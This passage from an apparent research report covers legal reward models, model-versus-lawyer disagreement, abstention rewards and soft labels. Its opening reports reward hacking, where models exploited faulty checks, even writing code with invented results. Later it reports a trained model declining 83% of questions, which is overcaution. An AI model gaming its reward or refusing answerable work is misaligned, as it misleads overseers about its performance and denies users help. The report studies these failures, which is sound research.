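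Faults that made the check accept wrong answers did more harm. When the check accepted numbers close to the right one, nearly every answer earned a reward by about step 50 and learning stalled. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models mostly kept doing the arithmetic, but their accuracy levelled off too low. When the word was "python", they began writing code with invented results, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Training could fail completely even when the fault affected very few answers at the start.

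A legal reward model could have a similar fault if its annotators tended to favour answers with long quotations from the statute. The policy model might then learn to quote at length, which would be harmful only if the quotations replaced its analysis of the facts. Egashira's experiments show why a developer can't rule this out by measuring errors before training begins, though they don't show how likely it is in law.

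Average results after training can also hide problems. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) used software tests that were already weak, without adding artificial errors, and found that training did not increase the overall share of wrong programs that passed. But nearly half of the reward the tests gave in error during that training went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks the researchers could identify in advance. The equivalent check for a legal model would compare its answers with those of new lawyers one provision at a time, because good agreement on settled provisions could hide a false pattern in a few contested ones.

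## Do language-model judges reproduce lawyers' disagreement?

A developer who can't afford a panel of lawyers for every case could ask several language models instead and use the split in their answers as the label. These labels would be useful only if the models divide roughly as lawyers do, and matching the lawyers' majority isn't enough to show that. If lawyers split 60–40 on every contested case and the models unanimously picked the majority's answer each time, each label would give that answer a share of 1 instead of 0.6.

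### Five models and 56 rules

He and colleagues, who pointed out that Constitutional AI never checks whether a rule applies, also measured how far models disagree when they apply rules. They begin with a set of "reasonable interpreters", whose readings must rely on the rule's text, have some legal or practical support and contain no contradictions. Each interpreter says whether an AI system's response complies with a rule. If a share *p* say yes, the disagreement is the entropy

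*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

which is 0 when they are unanimous and 1 when they divide evenly. The justices' 6–3 vote in *Smith* would score 0.92.

Two versions of Qwen, two of Gemma and one of Llama served as the interpreters. The team took 56 principles from the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models and reworded each as a rule about a single response. The responses came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The models applied all 56 rules to 1,000 conversations, and the five most divisive rules to 5,000.

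On 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half the conversations. The most divisive rule requires a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality". The models split on it in 94% of conversations, with an average entropy of 0.81. Five yes-or-no votes can only produce an entropy of 0, 0.72 (a 4–1 split) or 0.97 (a 3–2 split), so about 41% of the conversations must have split 4–1 and 53% must have split 3–2. Two of the five models picked at random would disagree about 48% of the time, the same rate as Samaha's appellate judges on paid voting time.

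The models may not have disagreed for the same reasons as the judges, though. Most of these conversations probably had nothing to do with equality, but the models had to answer yes or no. If the response is a recipe that doesn't mention equality, one model may count it as compliant and another as a violation. A lawyer would first ask whether the rule was relevant. The study included no statutes and no lawyers' votes, so it measures only agreement among models, all from 2024 or 2025, about one company's rules for AI.

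### Twelve ways to read a rule

He and colleagues then told all five models to interpret the rules by the same method. They wrote twelve instructions based on *Reading Law*, a book by Scalia and Garner. The "Narrow" instruction is to follow the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at their purpose, and the "Broad" instruction is to serve the purpose even if that means departing from the text. The other ten are more specific. For example, one is to treat a list as exclusive, and another is not to extend a rule to situations it doesn't address.

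| The response must... | Entropy with no instruction | Lowest entropy | Instruction that produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | Treat lists as exclusive |
| Show a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | Give every word some effect |
| Show flexibility and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | Treat lists as exclusive |
| Minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | Follow the purpose, or make the parts compatible |
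| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 | Make the parts compatible |

Most of the instructions reduced disagreement, but none worked best for every rule, and much disagreement remained even in the best cases. A few instructions increased it. Telling the models not to stretch the rule about human control raised its entropy from 0.64 to 0.67. Restricting the permitted methods can raise entropy, although the paper argues that it can't. For example, if nine of ten interpreters say yes, entropy is 0.47, but it rises to 1 if the developer keeps only one interpreter from each side.

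With no instruction, all five models leaned towards broad readings. When Narrow and Broad led to opposite answers, a model's default answer usually matched Broad. A court with several textualists would probably have a different balance of narrow and broad readings.

The team also gave all twelve instructions to a single model, Qwen2.5-32B. If the five models had disagreed because they used different methods, the same rules should have divided a single model told to switch methods. But the five most divisive rules in one experiment did not overlap with the five in the other. The equality rule, which split the five models most, never produced an entropy above 0.029 in the single model. A rule about opposing torture was among the most sensitive to the instructions, yet the five models agreed on it in 76% of conversations. Differences in method therefore probably explain little of the disagreement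 between models. A developer looking for contested cases would also get a different list depending on how it built the panel.

### Rewriting the rule

A developer who writes its own rules can also change the text. In one procedure, He and colleagues showed a small model a rule and three conversations on which the twelve readings had disagreed. The model proposed ten revisions, the team kept the one with the lowest average entropy, and the process repeated until entropy stopped falling by at least 0.01. In the other, they trained the small model by reinforcement learning with the reward

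0.8 × (1 − average entropy) + 0.2 × similarity to the original wording.

The best revisions of the five rules reduced entropy from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10 on conversations the small model had not seen. Seven people then judged whether each revision had substantially changed the rule's meaning. When the small model trained on all five rules together, most of the seven accepted every revision. The first procedure failed this check on four of the five rules. It turned a duty to minimise long-term risks for humanity into a duty to include an original song or rhyme that promotes safety. Interpreters can easily agree on whether a response contains a song, but the original rule was not meant to require one.

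Three of the five best revisions changed what the rule requires by replacing a duty to do something with a prohibition. The original torture rule requires a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, while the revision requires only that the response not "promote or condone" torture. (The paper's discussion swaps the two versions.) A recipe that never mentions torture clearly satisfies the revision but arguably not the original. The entropy fell at least partly because a response could now comply by saying nothing on the subject. A developer can change its own rules this way, but it can't change a statute such as § 924(c).

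### Doubt within raters and differences between them

Entropy treats every interpreter as sure of the answer. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, propose a measure called DELTA that allows for indecision. Each rater answers two questions about a case: does the policy permit it, and does the policy prohibit it? A rater who says that the policy permits the case and doesn't prohibit it scores 1, and one who says the reverse scores 0. A rater who gives the same answer to both questions scores ½. If *x̄* is the average score, disagreement on the case is

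*d* = 4*x̄*(1 − *x̄*).

The policy's DELTA score is the average of *d* over all the cases. This is twice the familiar 2*p*(1 − *p*), with the average score in place of the vote share, so it runs from 0 to 1. It also divides exactly into two parts:

*d* = (4/*ℓ*) Σ *x*ₖ(1 − *x*ₖ) + 4*s*²,

where *ℓ* is the number of raters, *x*ₖ is rater *k*'s score and *s*² is the variance of the scores. The first part comes from raters who are undecided themselves, and the second from differences between raters.

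Suppose six of ten lawyers score a case 1, two score it 0 and two score it ½. The average is 0.7, so *d* is 0.84, with 0.20 from the two lawyers' indecision and 0.64 from disagreement between lawyers. *d* would be 1 if all ten scored the case ½, entirely because of indecision, and also if five scored it 1 and five scored it 0, entirely because of disagreement.

The first part is only a rough measure of personal uncertainty. A lawyer who is 60% sure that a policy permits something may answer yes to the first question and no to the second, which scores 1 and records no doubt. Another may be certain that the policy doesn't address the case, answer no to both questions and score ½. The paper's example of such a case is a student who uses AI to quiz herself under a rule that students can't use AI for homework. Many lawyers would say that a prohibition permits whatever it doesn't cover, so part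 of this score may depend on how raters understand "permit".

### Did simulated raters match people?

Dong and colleagues also replaced the human raters with simulated ones. GPT-5 wrote short descriptions of people with opposing interests, such as a university administrator and a student activist. Gemini 2.5 Flash then wrote a paragraph about each person's values and answered the two questions as that person would.

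To check the simulation, the team wrote 20 university policies on speech and applied them to 20 real campus controversies. Thirty American adults, divided equally among Republicans, Independents and Democrats, rated each policy. The simulated and human rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.48, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. With only 20 policies, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.05 to 0.76. The team deliberately included both precise rules and platitudes, such as a commitment to truth, and this mix should have made the policies easier to rank.

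Asking a model directly to rate each policy's ambiguity worked less well. In another set of 20 policies, the team made some sound vague but apply clearly, and others sound precise but divide the simulated raters. The direct ratings ranked these policies in nearly the reverse of the intended order, while DELTA separated the two types correctly. But the team designed this set to expose the weakness of direct ratings, and no people rated the policies.

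Adding more simulated raters would probably not help much. Ten raters and ten cases gave a similar ranking to the full set of 30 raters and 20 cases, with a correlation of 0.87. The simulated ranking therefore changes little as raters and cases are added, whether or not it matches the ranking people would give.

The test also compared whole policies, but a soft label requires the vote share on a single case. Two policies can have the same DELTA score even if people disagree about different cases under each one. A developer could reasonably use simulated scores to choose which provisions to send to lawyers first, but the evidence doesn't support recording those scores as lawyers' votes.

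### Three bar examiners and 26 models

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) is the closest comparison with legal professionals. Twenty-six language models and three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council marked the same 15 essays on business law. Each marker had the question, the official grading regulation, a reference answer and the candidate's essay. The regulation awards up to 10 points, depending on whether the conclusion is right and how good the reasoning is.

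On ten of the essays, the regulation settled how to grade the answer, and the examiners and models were equally consistent, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75. The other five essays answered a question about a company director's authority. Some candidates reached the right conclusion but cited only section 1023 of the code, omitting section 1023/1, the good-faith exception that decided the case. The regulation doesn't specify how serious that omission is. Two examiners treated these answers as good and gave them 6 to 8 points, while the third gave them 1 or 2. The examiners' alpha on the five essays was −0.34, meaning they agreed less than expected by chance.

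None of the 26 models reproduced the third examiner's reading. Twenty-two scored the contested answers in or near the majority's range, and three scored them between that range and the third examiner's. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest, averaging 2.33, but didn't score consistently in the third examiner's range. The pattern held for large and small models from different companies, and a model's performance on the exam questions didn't predict which reading its scores would match.

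Over all 15 essays, three leading models had an alpha of 0.77, compared with 0.36 for the examiners. The models were more consistent mainly because one of the two readings was missing, so a developer who looked only at alpha might mistake their consistency for better grading.

The usual way of choosing a model judge makes this more likely, because developers often pick the model that agrees best with a human panel. On the contested essays, a model that shared the third examiner's view would agree less with the panel's average, so developers would tend to reject it.

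Three examiners are too few to show how large a minority holds the stricter reading that all 26 models missed. If a third of all examiners held it and each model independently had a one-in-three chance of adopting it, the chance that no model would is about 1 in 38,000. If both figures were 5%, that chance is about 26%. All the contested answers also came from one question, and the disputed text was a grading regulation rather than a statute. Still, the examiners had to decide how a written rule applied to a situation it didn't mention, which is close to the problem lawyers face with a statute.

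### Ordinary readers and a model's confidence

Some American judges have asked language models what ordinary people mean by a word. In *Snell*, a dispute over whether insurance for "landscaping" covered work on an in-ground trampoline, Judge Kevin Newsom argued that models might help because they are trained on a large amount of everyday writing.

In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 15 language models about 138 scenarios from insurance disputes, such as whether a GPS device in a car is a car accessory. An earlier survey had put the same scenarios to 1,338 native English speakers in the United States. The team worded each question in nine ways, for example by replacing "yes or no" with "no or yes", adding a "not", or swapping the order of two lettered options. Small changes like these could lead to very different conclusions. The models' answers correlated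 at best moderately with the survey respondents', and only for some models and wordings.

The study used contracts and lay readers, so its results are indirect evidence about lawyers and statutes. The models tested were GPT-4 and fourteen open-weight models, so more recent models may do better.

The team also tested whether a model's internal probabilities were more informative than its written answers. It compared the probability a model gave to "yes" or "no" as its first word with the survey responses, and found neither the probabilities nor the written answers reliable. Asking a model to state its confidence is a different test. In the study by He and colleagues, models gave a confidence score from 0 to 100, but the study's entropy measure uses only the yes-or-no answers.

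Lawyers can all give the same answer while each has doubts about it, so a confidence score of 70% could correctly reflect how doubtful a question is and still be wrong about the share of lawyers who would choose that answer. A developer would have to check the scores against lawyers' votes on the same cases, including contested ones, because the French classifiers were much more overconfident on disputed passages than on undisputed ones.

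### Several readings reduced to one

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, argue that models often give a single meaning to a term that has several legitimate ones, which they call ambiguity collapse. The user doesn't see the other meanings and gets a plain yes or no in a borderline case. In *Snell*, "landscaping" could mean changing how land looks or maintaining what grows on it. A judge would normally compare such meanings and publish reasons that others could criticise or challenge on appeal. The model gave a confident answer with a neat explanation, but gave the opposite answer to some other prompts.

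They criticise He and colleagues for treating disagreement between models as noise. They argue that if models disagree about what benefits humanity, it's because the rule leaves a moral choice to whoever applies it, and reasonable people make that choice differently. They would be more worried if every model agreed, because nobody would then notice that the rule required a choice.

The argument is conceptual and includes no measurement of how often collapse occurs. The Thai essays support it fairly well, because two defensible readings existed and the models left one out. The argument is less convincing about splits between models. When models disagree over whether a recipe recognises a right to equality, they may only be handling an irrelevant rule differently. A split between models can come from a real choice between meanings or from a quirk of the test, and the vote count alone doesn't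 show which.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to choose one meaning to be useful. But a reward model applies the one it chooses to every answer it scores, so a reading missing from the labels is likely to be missing from the policy model's answers too.

### Shared errors and accidental disagreement

Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so their votes are not independent. If the votes of any two models have a correlation of *ρ*, a panel of *n* models estimates an average only as precisely as

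*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones would. With a correlation of 0.5, chosen for illustration, 26 models are worth about two independent ones. Adding models makes the panel look larger without adding much information.

Shared training can also make every model wrong in the same way. If most of the models' training text about § 924(c) predates the 1998 amendment on possession, they could all classify a dealer who keeps a gun nearby for protection as outside the statute. Their agreement would look like evidence that the case is settled. Testing them on *Smith* would show little, because a model may have memorized the Supreme Court's ruling. The Thai examiners avoided this problem by writing new questions and reference answers before the study began.

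Models can also disagree for reasons unrelated to legal argument. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, wrote 500 questions based on real cases and asked leading models of the time which side should win. The models sometimes gave different answers to an identical question, even on the setting meant to remove randomness. Purushothama and colleagues describe a test by Choi that used 2,000 paraphrases of each of five legal questions and found that models were very sensitive to wording.

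If a model answers "covered" for 60% of the paraphrases of a question, that percentage doesn't measure how many lawyers would say yes, although it looks like the vote share in a 60–40 case. A lawyer who read all the paraphrases would recognise them as one question and normally give one answer.

A developer can use the earlier formula for lawyers' slips to estimate how much of the disagreement between two models comes from this instability. If the models differ on 30% of cases and each changes its answer on 20% when the wording changes, their settled answers differ on about 17% of cases (0.10/0.60). The formula assumes that the two models' reversals are independent, which shared training makes doubtful.

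Unstable answers can still help find doubtful cases. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation system that checks each post against several paraphrases of the same policy and sends the post to human policymakers when the results conflict. A developer could likewise send statutory cases with conflicting answers to lawyers, though this would miss any case in which the models consistently choose one of two defensible readings.

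## When should a contested case be labelled as an abstention?

If a developer's lawyers disagree about a case, the developer can choose a label that trains the model to give no definite answer, rather than recording either side's answer. This seems the honest choice for *Smith*, since the label "covered" leaves out the three dissents. But developers use "abstention" for several training practices, which teach a model different things.

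### Three practices with one name

Some developers label abstention as the correct answer in contested cases. For the gun-for-drugs trade under § 924(c), the preferred response would call the point contested, and the rejected responses would conclude "covered" or "not covered". The reward model then learns to score abstention above either conclusion in similar cases, but it doesn't learn which conclusion is stronger. The developer also has to decide in advance which cases are contested.

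Others drop the case from training. Franzone and colleagues compared 3,600 pairs of answers about Victorian criminal law and discarded every tie, which left 1,220 pairs. The ties came from a language model's marks, not from disagreement among lawyers. If a developer discarded contested cases in this way, the model would have to extrapolate from settled ones, such as the dealer who holds a gun to a buyer's head. Those cases all have near-certain labels, so nothing in training would teach the model to give a less confident answer about the gun trade.

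A developer can also give the model a fixed score for declining any question, set between the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one, without identifying the contested cases beforehand. The model learns to decline when answering is likely to score lower, which can happen in a contested case but also on a tax question that any tax lawyer would find easy.

### The answering threshold

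The idea behind the payoff comes from Chow's 1970 paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, which derived the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that can refuse to classify an item. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes the rule using one penalty for a mistake and another for a refusal. The system should refuse whenever the expected penalty for classifying is higher than the penalty for refusing.

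The same reasoning works with rewards. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −*c* and declining earns *a*. If the model's best answer has a chance *q* of being right, answering earns on average

*q* − *c*(1 − *q*).

This is more than *a* only when

*q* > (*a* + *c*)/(1 + *c*).

The table applies this threshold to *Smith*, taking the justices' 67% vote share as the chance that "covered" is right.

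| Reward for declining (*a*) | Penalty for a wrong answer (*c*) | Answer only above | Best response in *Smith* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | "Covered" |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | "Covered" |
| 0 | 3 | 75% | Decline |
| 0 | 9 | 90% | Decline |
| 0.5 | 1 | 75% | Decline |

The top row shows how most tests grade language models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Under that grading, even a wild guess has a higher expected score than declining to answer. The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake, which is the formula above with *a* = 0. (The paper's examples list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but the formula gives 3.) A peer-reviewed paper by the same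 team, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), repeats the argument that grading on accuracy rewards unwarranted guessing.

Several training experiments use the rewards in the second row, which are 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a mistake. These rewards favour declining only when the chance of being right is below 50%, as when guessing a stranger's birthday, where it is about one in 365. But a question about whether a statute applies has only two possible answers, and the likelier one always has at least a 50% chance of being right. A model that knows the odds therefore never gains by declining, even if lawyers are evenly split. To get abstentions on yes-or-no questions, a developer has to penalize mistakes more than it rewards right answers, or give a positive reward for declining.

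One mistake may also be more harmful than the other. Telling a client that a criminal statute doesn't cover his plan, when it does, could send him to prison, while the opposite mistake might only lose him a deal. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong "not covered" loses 9, a wrong "covered" loses 1, and declining earns nothing. The model should then answer "covered" when the chance of coverage is above 50%, answer "not covered" when it is below 10%, and decline in between.

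### What "right" means when the experts split

The threshold depends on the chance of being right, which in a contested case depends on who is grading.

If a new random expert grades each answer, the chance that an answer is marked correct is the share of experts who agree with it. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, "covered" earns an average of 0.67 − 3 × 0.33, or about −0.33, in *Smith*, so the model does better by declining. Over many cases, this penalty has roughly the same effect as labelling a case "contested" whenever the majority is smaller than 75%. So a developer who picks a cut-off for abstention labels is also judging how bad a wrong answer is, even if nobody has discussed it.

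The result is different if the grade comes from a stored majority answer. A model can put the probability that most lawyers would say "covered" near 100% while predicting that 40% would disagree. By its own estimate, answering "covered" will then be marked right nearly every time, so the grading gives no incentive to abstain. The same is true if the stored answer is a court's ruling.

A developer who keeps hard labels and adds a reward for declining will therefore get a model that declines when it can't predict the label. That is useful, but it doesn't teach the model to report that lawyers disagree. To do that, the developer has to grade the model against answers from several experts or against a label that marks the case as contested.

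### What happens when models train with a reward for declining

Language models don't reliably decline to answer without special training. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that had no definite answer, for example because details were missing, a premise was false or there was no agreed answer. Larger models were hardly better at declining than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning declined 24% less on average than the versions without it. Their reasoning often included doubts, but their final answers were still definite. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models have internal signs that a problem can't be solved but fail to decline. The models in *AbstentionBench* date from 2025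 or earlier, so the rates are probably out of date.

Kirichenko and colleagues followed a model through successive stages of training and found that it got worse at abstaining after reinforcement learning against automatic checks. This result matters for anyone training on hard labels, because they suspect that a clear-cut reward for correct answers discourages a model from admitting uncertainty.

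Rewarding abstention can reverse this. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models on factual questions with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. They compared this with a reward that treated declining as a wrong answer. They also tried recording "I don't know" as the correct answer to any question the model got wrong in all 256 attempts. The table gives averages over four tests for Llama-3.1-8B, which could consult retrieved documents.

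| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| "I don't know" recorded as the correct answer | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| Declining rewarded like a wrong answer | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The separate reward for declining reduced right answers by 7.8 points and wrong answers by 28.9 points. This is worthwhile unless a wrong answer does less than about a quarter as much harm as a right one does good (7.8/28.9 = 0.27). The comparison with recorded "I don't know" answers is less direct because that version learned by imitating examples, while the two below it used reinforcement learning.

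The same rewards can also make a model decline far too often. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used them to train Qwen2.5-7B on a set of factual questions. The trained model declined 83.0% of the time and answered 11.9% correctly, down from 23.0% before training. A version trained with no credit for declining answered 37.0% correctly.

Gao and colleagues trace the problem to the way GRPO scores each answer relative to its group. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In a group with seven wrong answers at −1 and one abstention at 0, GRPO rescales the abstention to about +2.6 and each wrong answer to about −0.4, so training pushes strongly towards abstaining. Lowering the reward for abstaining, say to −0.9, wouldn't help in such a group, because the rescaled scores would be exactly the same.

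The size of the reward still matters in groups that include a right answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the size directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers, and that moderate rewards worked without severe losses, particularly in larger models.

*KARL* addresses this by training the model mainly for right answers at first, and later rewarding it for declining only on questions where none of its sampled answers is correct. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B answered 42.7% of the same questions correctly and 16.7% incorrectly, and declined 40.6%. Under the fixed rewards, those figures were 34.9%, 11.5% and 53.6%.

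That remedy would work badly for contested statutes. A model that answers "covered" 60% of the time and "not covered" otherwise will produce both answers in about 98% of groups of eight answers. One of them must match the stored label, so the method would classify the question as one the model can answer and penalise the model for declining. The 256-attempt test in *TruthRL* has the same weakness, because both methods detect questions whose answer the model can't produce, and any model can produce "covered" and "not covered".

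### Legal tests of abstention

The largest legal test here is in *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026), which uses CaseHOLD, a dataset of passages from US court opinions. Each passage cites an earlier case, and the model has to pick the holding, or legal ruling, for which the court cited it. Demir added the option "none of these" to 5,314 items and, in 1,670 of them, replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

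Six models that write text chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of the items where the correct one was missing. Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of text. The most cautious of these, Jev, chose a wrong holding in 30% of the items without a correct option, but it also declined to answer 26% of the items with one. The best text model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, declined only 4% of the items with a correct option.

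Combining two models gave a better result. Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a decision model chose the same option, and otherwise sent the item to a person. This reduced wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4% of items and barely changed the share of correct answers (78.5% to 78.0%). But it also raised needless reviews, where the correct holding was available, from 3.0% to 12.7%. If a wrong citation is *k* times as bad as a needless review, the combination is better whenever *k* is above about 1.1 (9.7/9.0). Demir knows of no empirical estimate of *k*, but lawyers would probably put it higher than that, because courts have sanctioned lawyers for filing wrong citations.

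Whether a model should abstain depends on the legal context it has been given. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of questions about statutes, treats abstention as a safeguard when a model has to answer from memory, but as a failure of reasoning when it has the full legal context. Treating it as a failure is fair if the context settles the question. In *Smith*, though, the justices had the full context and still disagreed, so a benchmark built on this rule would penalise a model for calling the case contested.

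Demir removed the correct holding, and Franzone's team removed the relevant passage. Neither test includes cases on which lawyers disagree even when they have all the relevant material. The results show that models can learn to detect a missing source, though many don't without help. It's much less clear whether they could learn to recognise a contested provision, since its text may contain no visible sign of the disagreement.

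### Should a developer use abstention labels?

The main argument for abstention labels is that they don't reward false certainty. Rewards that follow the experts' votes push the policy model towards the majority's answer every time, whereas under an abstention label the model doesn't earn the top reward for concluding either that the statute applies or that it doesn't.

Abstaining also lets a lawyer take over, who can ask for more facts, check recent decisions and find out how much risk the client will accept. Demir's results suggest that handing cases over can be worthwhile even when many referrals turn out to be unnecessary.

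An abstention label can be right for a contested case even though courts have to decide such cases and have doctrines such as lenity to help them. Most users of a legal model aren't asking it to decide a case, and "courts disagree" may be its most accurate answer. Abstention is harder to justify for a model that drafts opinions or forecasts rulings, because declining to answer would defeat its purpose. An abstention label would also be wrong where lenity leads lawyers to agree on the outcome despite unclear wording.

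An abstention label should cover only the conclusion about whether the statute applies, because clients still need advice and a model can give it without settling that question. The employer in Samaha's Election Law case has to decide whether to pay his workers for the hours they spent voting, and hearing that judges are divided doesn't help him much. A model could advise him that a few hours' pay may cost less than a lawsuit, and that paying avoids the dispute whichever reading is right.

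The problem is harder for an AI agent that acts on its own. If an agent running the payroll declines to decide, the workers go unpaid, just as if it had decided that the statute didn't apply. Declining therefore has its own downside, and the reward for it should be lower. With *a* = −0.5 and *c* = 3, the threshold falls from 75% to 62.5%. With *a* = −0.5 and *c* = 1, it falls to 25%, so in a yes-or-no case the agent should always choose. Where possible, a developer should give the agent a safe default, such as holding the disputed amount and alerting a manager before payday, because an abstention label alone doesn't specify what the agent should do.

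The most serious practical objection to labelling contested cases as abstentions is that a model may learn to decline whenever a question looks hard. The Qwen model that declined 83% of the time shows how frequent abstention can become. Difficulty is also a poor guide to disagreement, since the lawyers in Kahan's experiment agreed more about "knowingly" than about "junk", which seems the easier term.

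A developer can reduce this risk by training on cases where disagreement doesn't track length or technical language, such as long, technical cases with a settled answer and short, plain ones that divide lawyers. The developer should also report how often the model declines settled cases, as Demir does for items with a correct holding, because a model can easily achieve a low rate of wrong answers by declining everything.

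These arguments support an abstention label when a wrong answer is much worse than a referral, a person is available to take the question, and the experts' majority is too small to justify the risk of a wrong answer. They don't support it when the model must choose anyway, or when the user wants to know which side is more likely to win.

### What a useful abstention contains

"I can't answer that" would satisfy many abstention labels but help almost nobody. For the gun trade in 1992, a useful response would explain that courts disagreed about whether trading a gun counts as using it. The statute applies if "uses" includes using a gun as payment, but not if it means using the gun as a weapon. The response would add that the answer depended on where the trial took place, because the Eleventh and Ninth Circuits had ruled opposite ways.

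This response gives both readings and what would decide between them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues criticize unqualified yes-or-no answers in the trampoline case for leaving out the competing meanings.

When the answer depends on a missing fact, the model should ask for it instead of abstaining. Suppose a user writes only that a gun was traded for drugs. *Smith* and *Watson* treat the two parties to such a trade differently, so the model should ask which party the user means. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), a paper about people without lawyers, cites a study by Yang and colleagues in which models silently assumed missing details 41.1% of the time. If a developer uses the label "abstain" for both missing facts and unsettled law, the model may tell this user that the law is unsettled when one more question would have produced an answer.

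Graders also need a precise definition of abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues count any response that avoids a direct answer as an abstention, including one that only adds caveats or answers part of the question. The grading instructions in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) come closer to what a contested case requires, because they accept a statement that a subjective question has no single objective answer. But neither definition requires the response to state the competing readings. People also disagree about what counts as declining. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), three annotators sorted 70 responses by type with an average kappa of 0.57, and most of the disagreements involved responses that used the standard abstention sentence and then rejected the question's premise.

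A reward model can also learn to recognise an abstention by its length. Franzone and colleagues found that abstentions were often shorter than the unsupported answers they were paired with. The model Ministral-8B preferred the right response in 59.3% of their legal test pairs before training and 61.9% after training on the original legal pairs. When they rewrote responses to similar lengths, the figure rose to 81.8%, and adding general, non-legal pairs raised it to 84.9%. No legal experts checked these preferences. In a contested case, the model could instead learn to associate abstention with longer responses, because a response that sets out both readings will often be longer than a plain "covered". The developer would then need to include some long definite answers and some short abstentions in the training pairs.

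Finally, a model that is allowed to decline may leave out the part of its answer that a reader could check. *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026) tested models on Taiwanese law and told them they could omit citations. Three of the four models named a specific article only about 5% of the time, but 85.7% of their responses without one still referred to the law in vague terms, such as "under the Civil Code". Their choice of answer changed less than their citations did. A developer who rewards abstentions should therefore require the model to name the provision and the decisions on each side, so that a lawyer can check whether the disagreement is real. The developer should also mark down a response that invents a dispute, such as one claiming that lawyers differ on whether the dealer who held a gun to a buyer's head used the gun.

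## When should a contested case be labelled with a probability?

An answer that only sets out both readings of a statute doesn't show which one most lawyers accept. A soft label can supply that information. If 70% of a group of lawyers think a provision covers a case, the developer stores 0.7 as the label, and a model learns either to predict that number or to state it in its answers.

### Training on a vote share

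The usual loss for a soft label is the average log loss described earlier, −*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*), where *p* is the stored vote share and *q* is the model's probability for "covered". It is lowest when *q* = *p*. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) shows why by splitting the loss into two parts. One is the entropy of the votes, which the model can't change. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the experts' and is zero only when they match. If 70% of the experts vote "covered", the entropy is 0.61 with natural logarithms. A prediction of 0.9 has a loss of 0.76, and the extra 0.15 is the divergence.

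A developer who has kept every vote can also train on one vote at a time, drawn at random each time training returns to the case. According to *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), this has the same objective on average as training on the soft label, but the draws add variation that grows with disagreement. The soft label also avoids the earlier problem of a model memorising a single vote, because a model that memorises the soft label still predicts 0.7.

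### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule penalises a stated probability once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if the expected penalty is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one. Here the outcome is a randomly drawn expert's answer on whether the statute applies, so a proper rule gives the lowest expected penalty for stating the share of experts who say it does.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for "covered" and 0 for "not covered". The table applies it to a 70–30 case.

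| Forecast | Penalty if the expert says "covered" | Penalty if the expert says "not covered" | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 |

If a share *p* of experts say the statute applies and the forecast is *q*, the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term comes from the experts' disagreement, and no forecast can avoid it. The second is the added penalty for stating the wrong share. When *p* is 0.7, the first term is 0.21, and a forecast of 1.0 adds 0.09.

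Some reasonable-looking penalties aren't proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, and the true probability were 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 would have an average penalty of 0.42 and a forecast of 1.0 only 0.30, so the model would learn to forecast 1.0.

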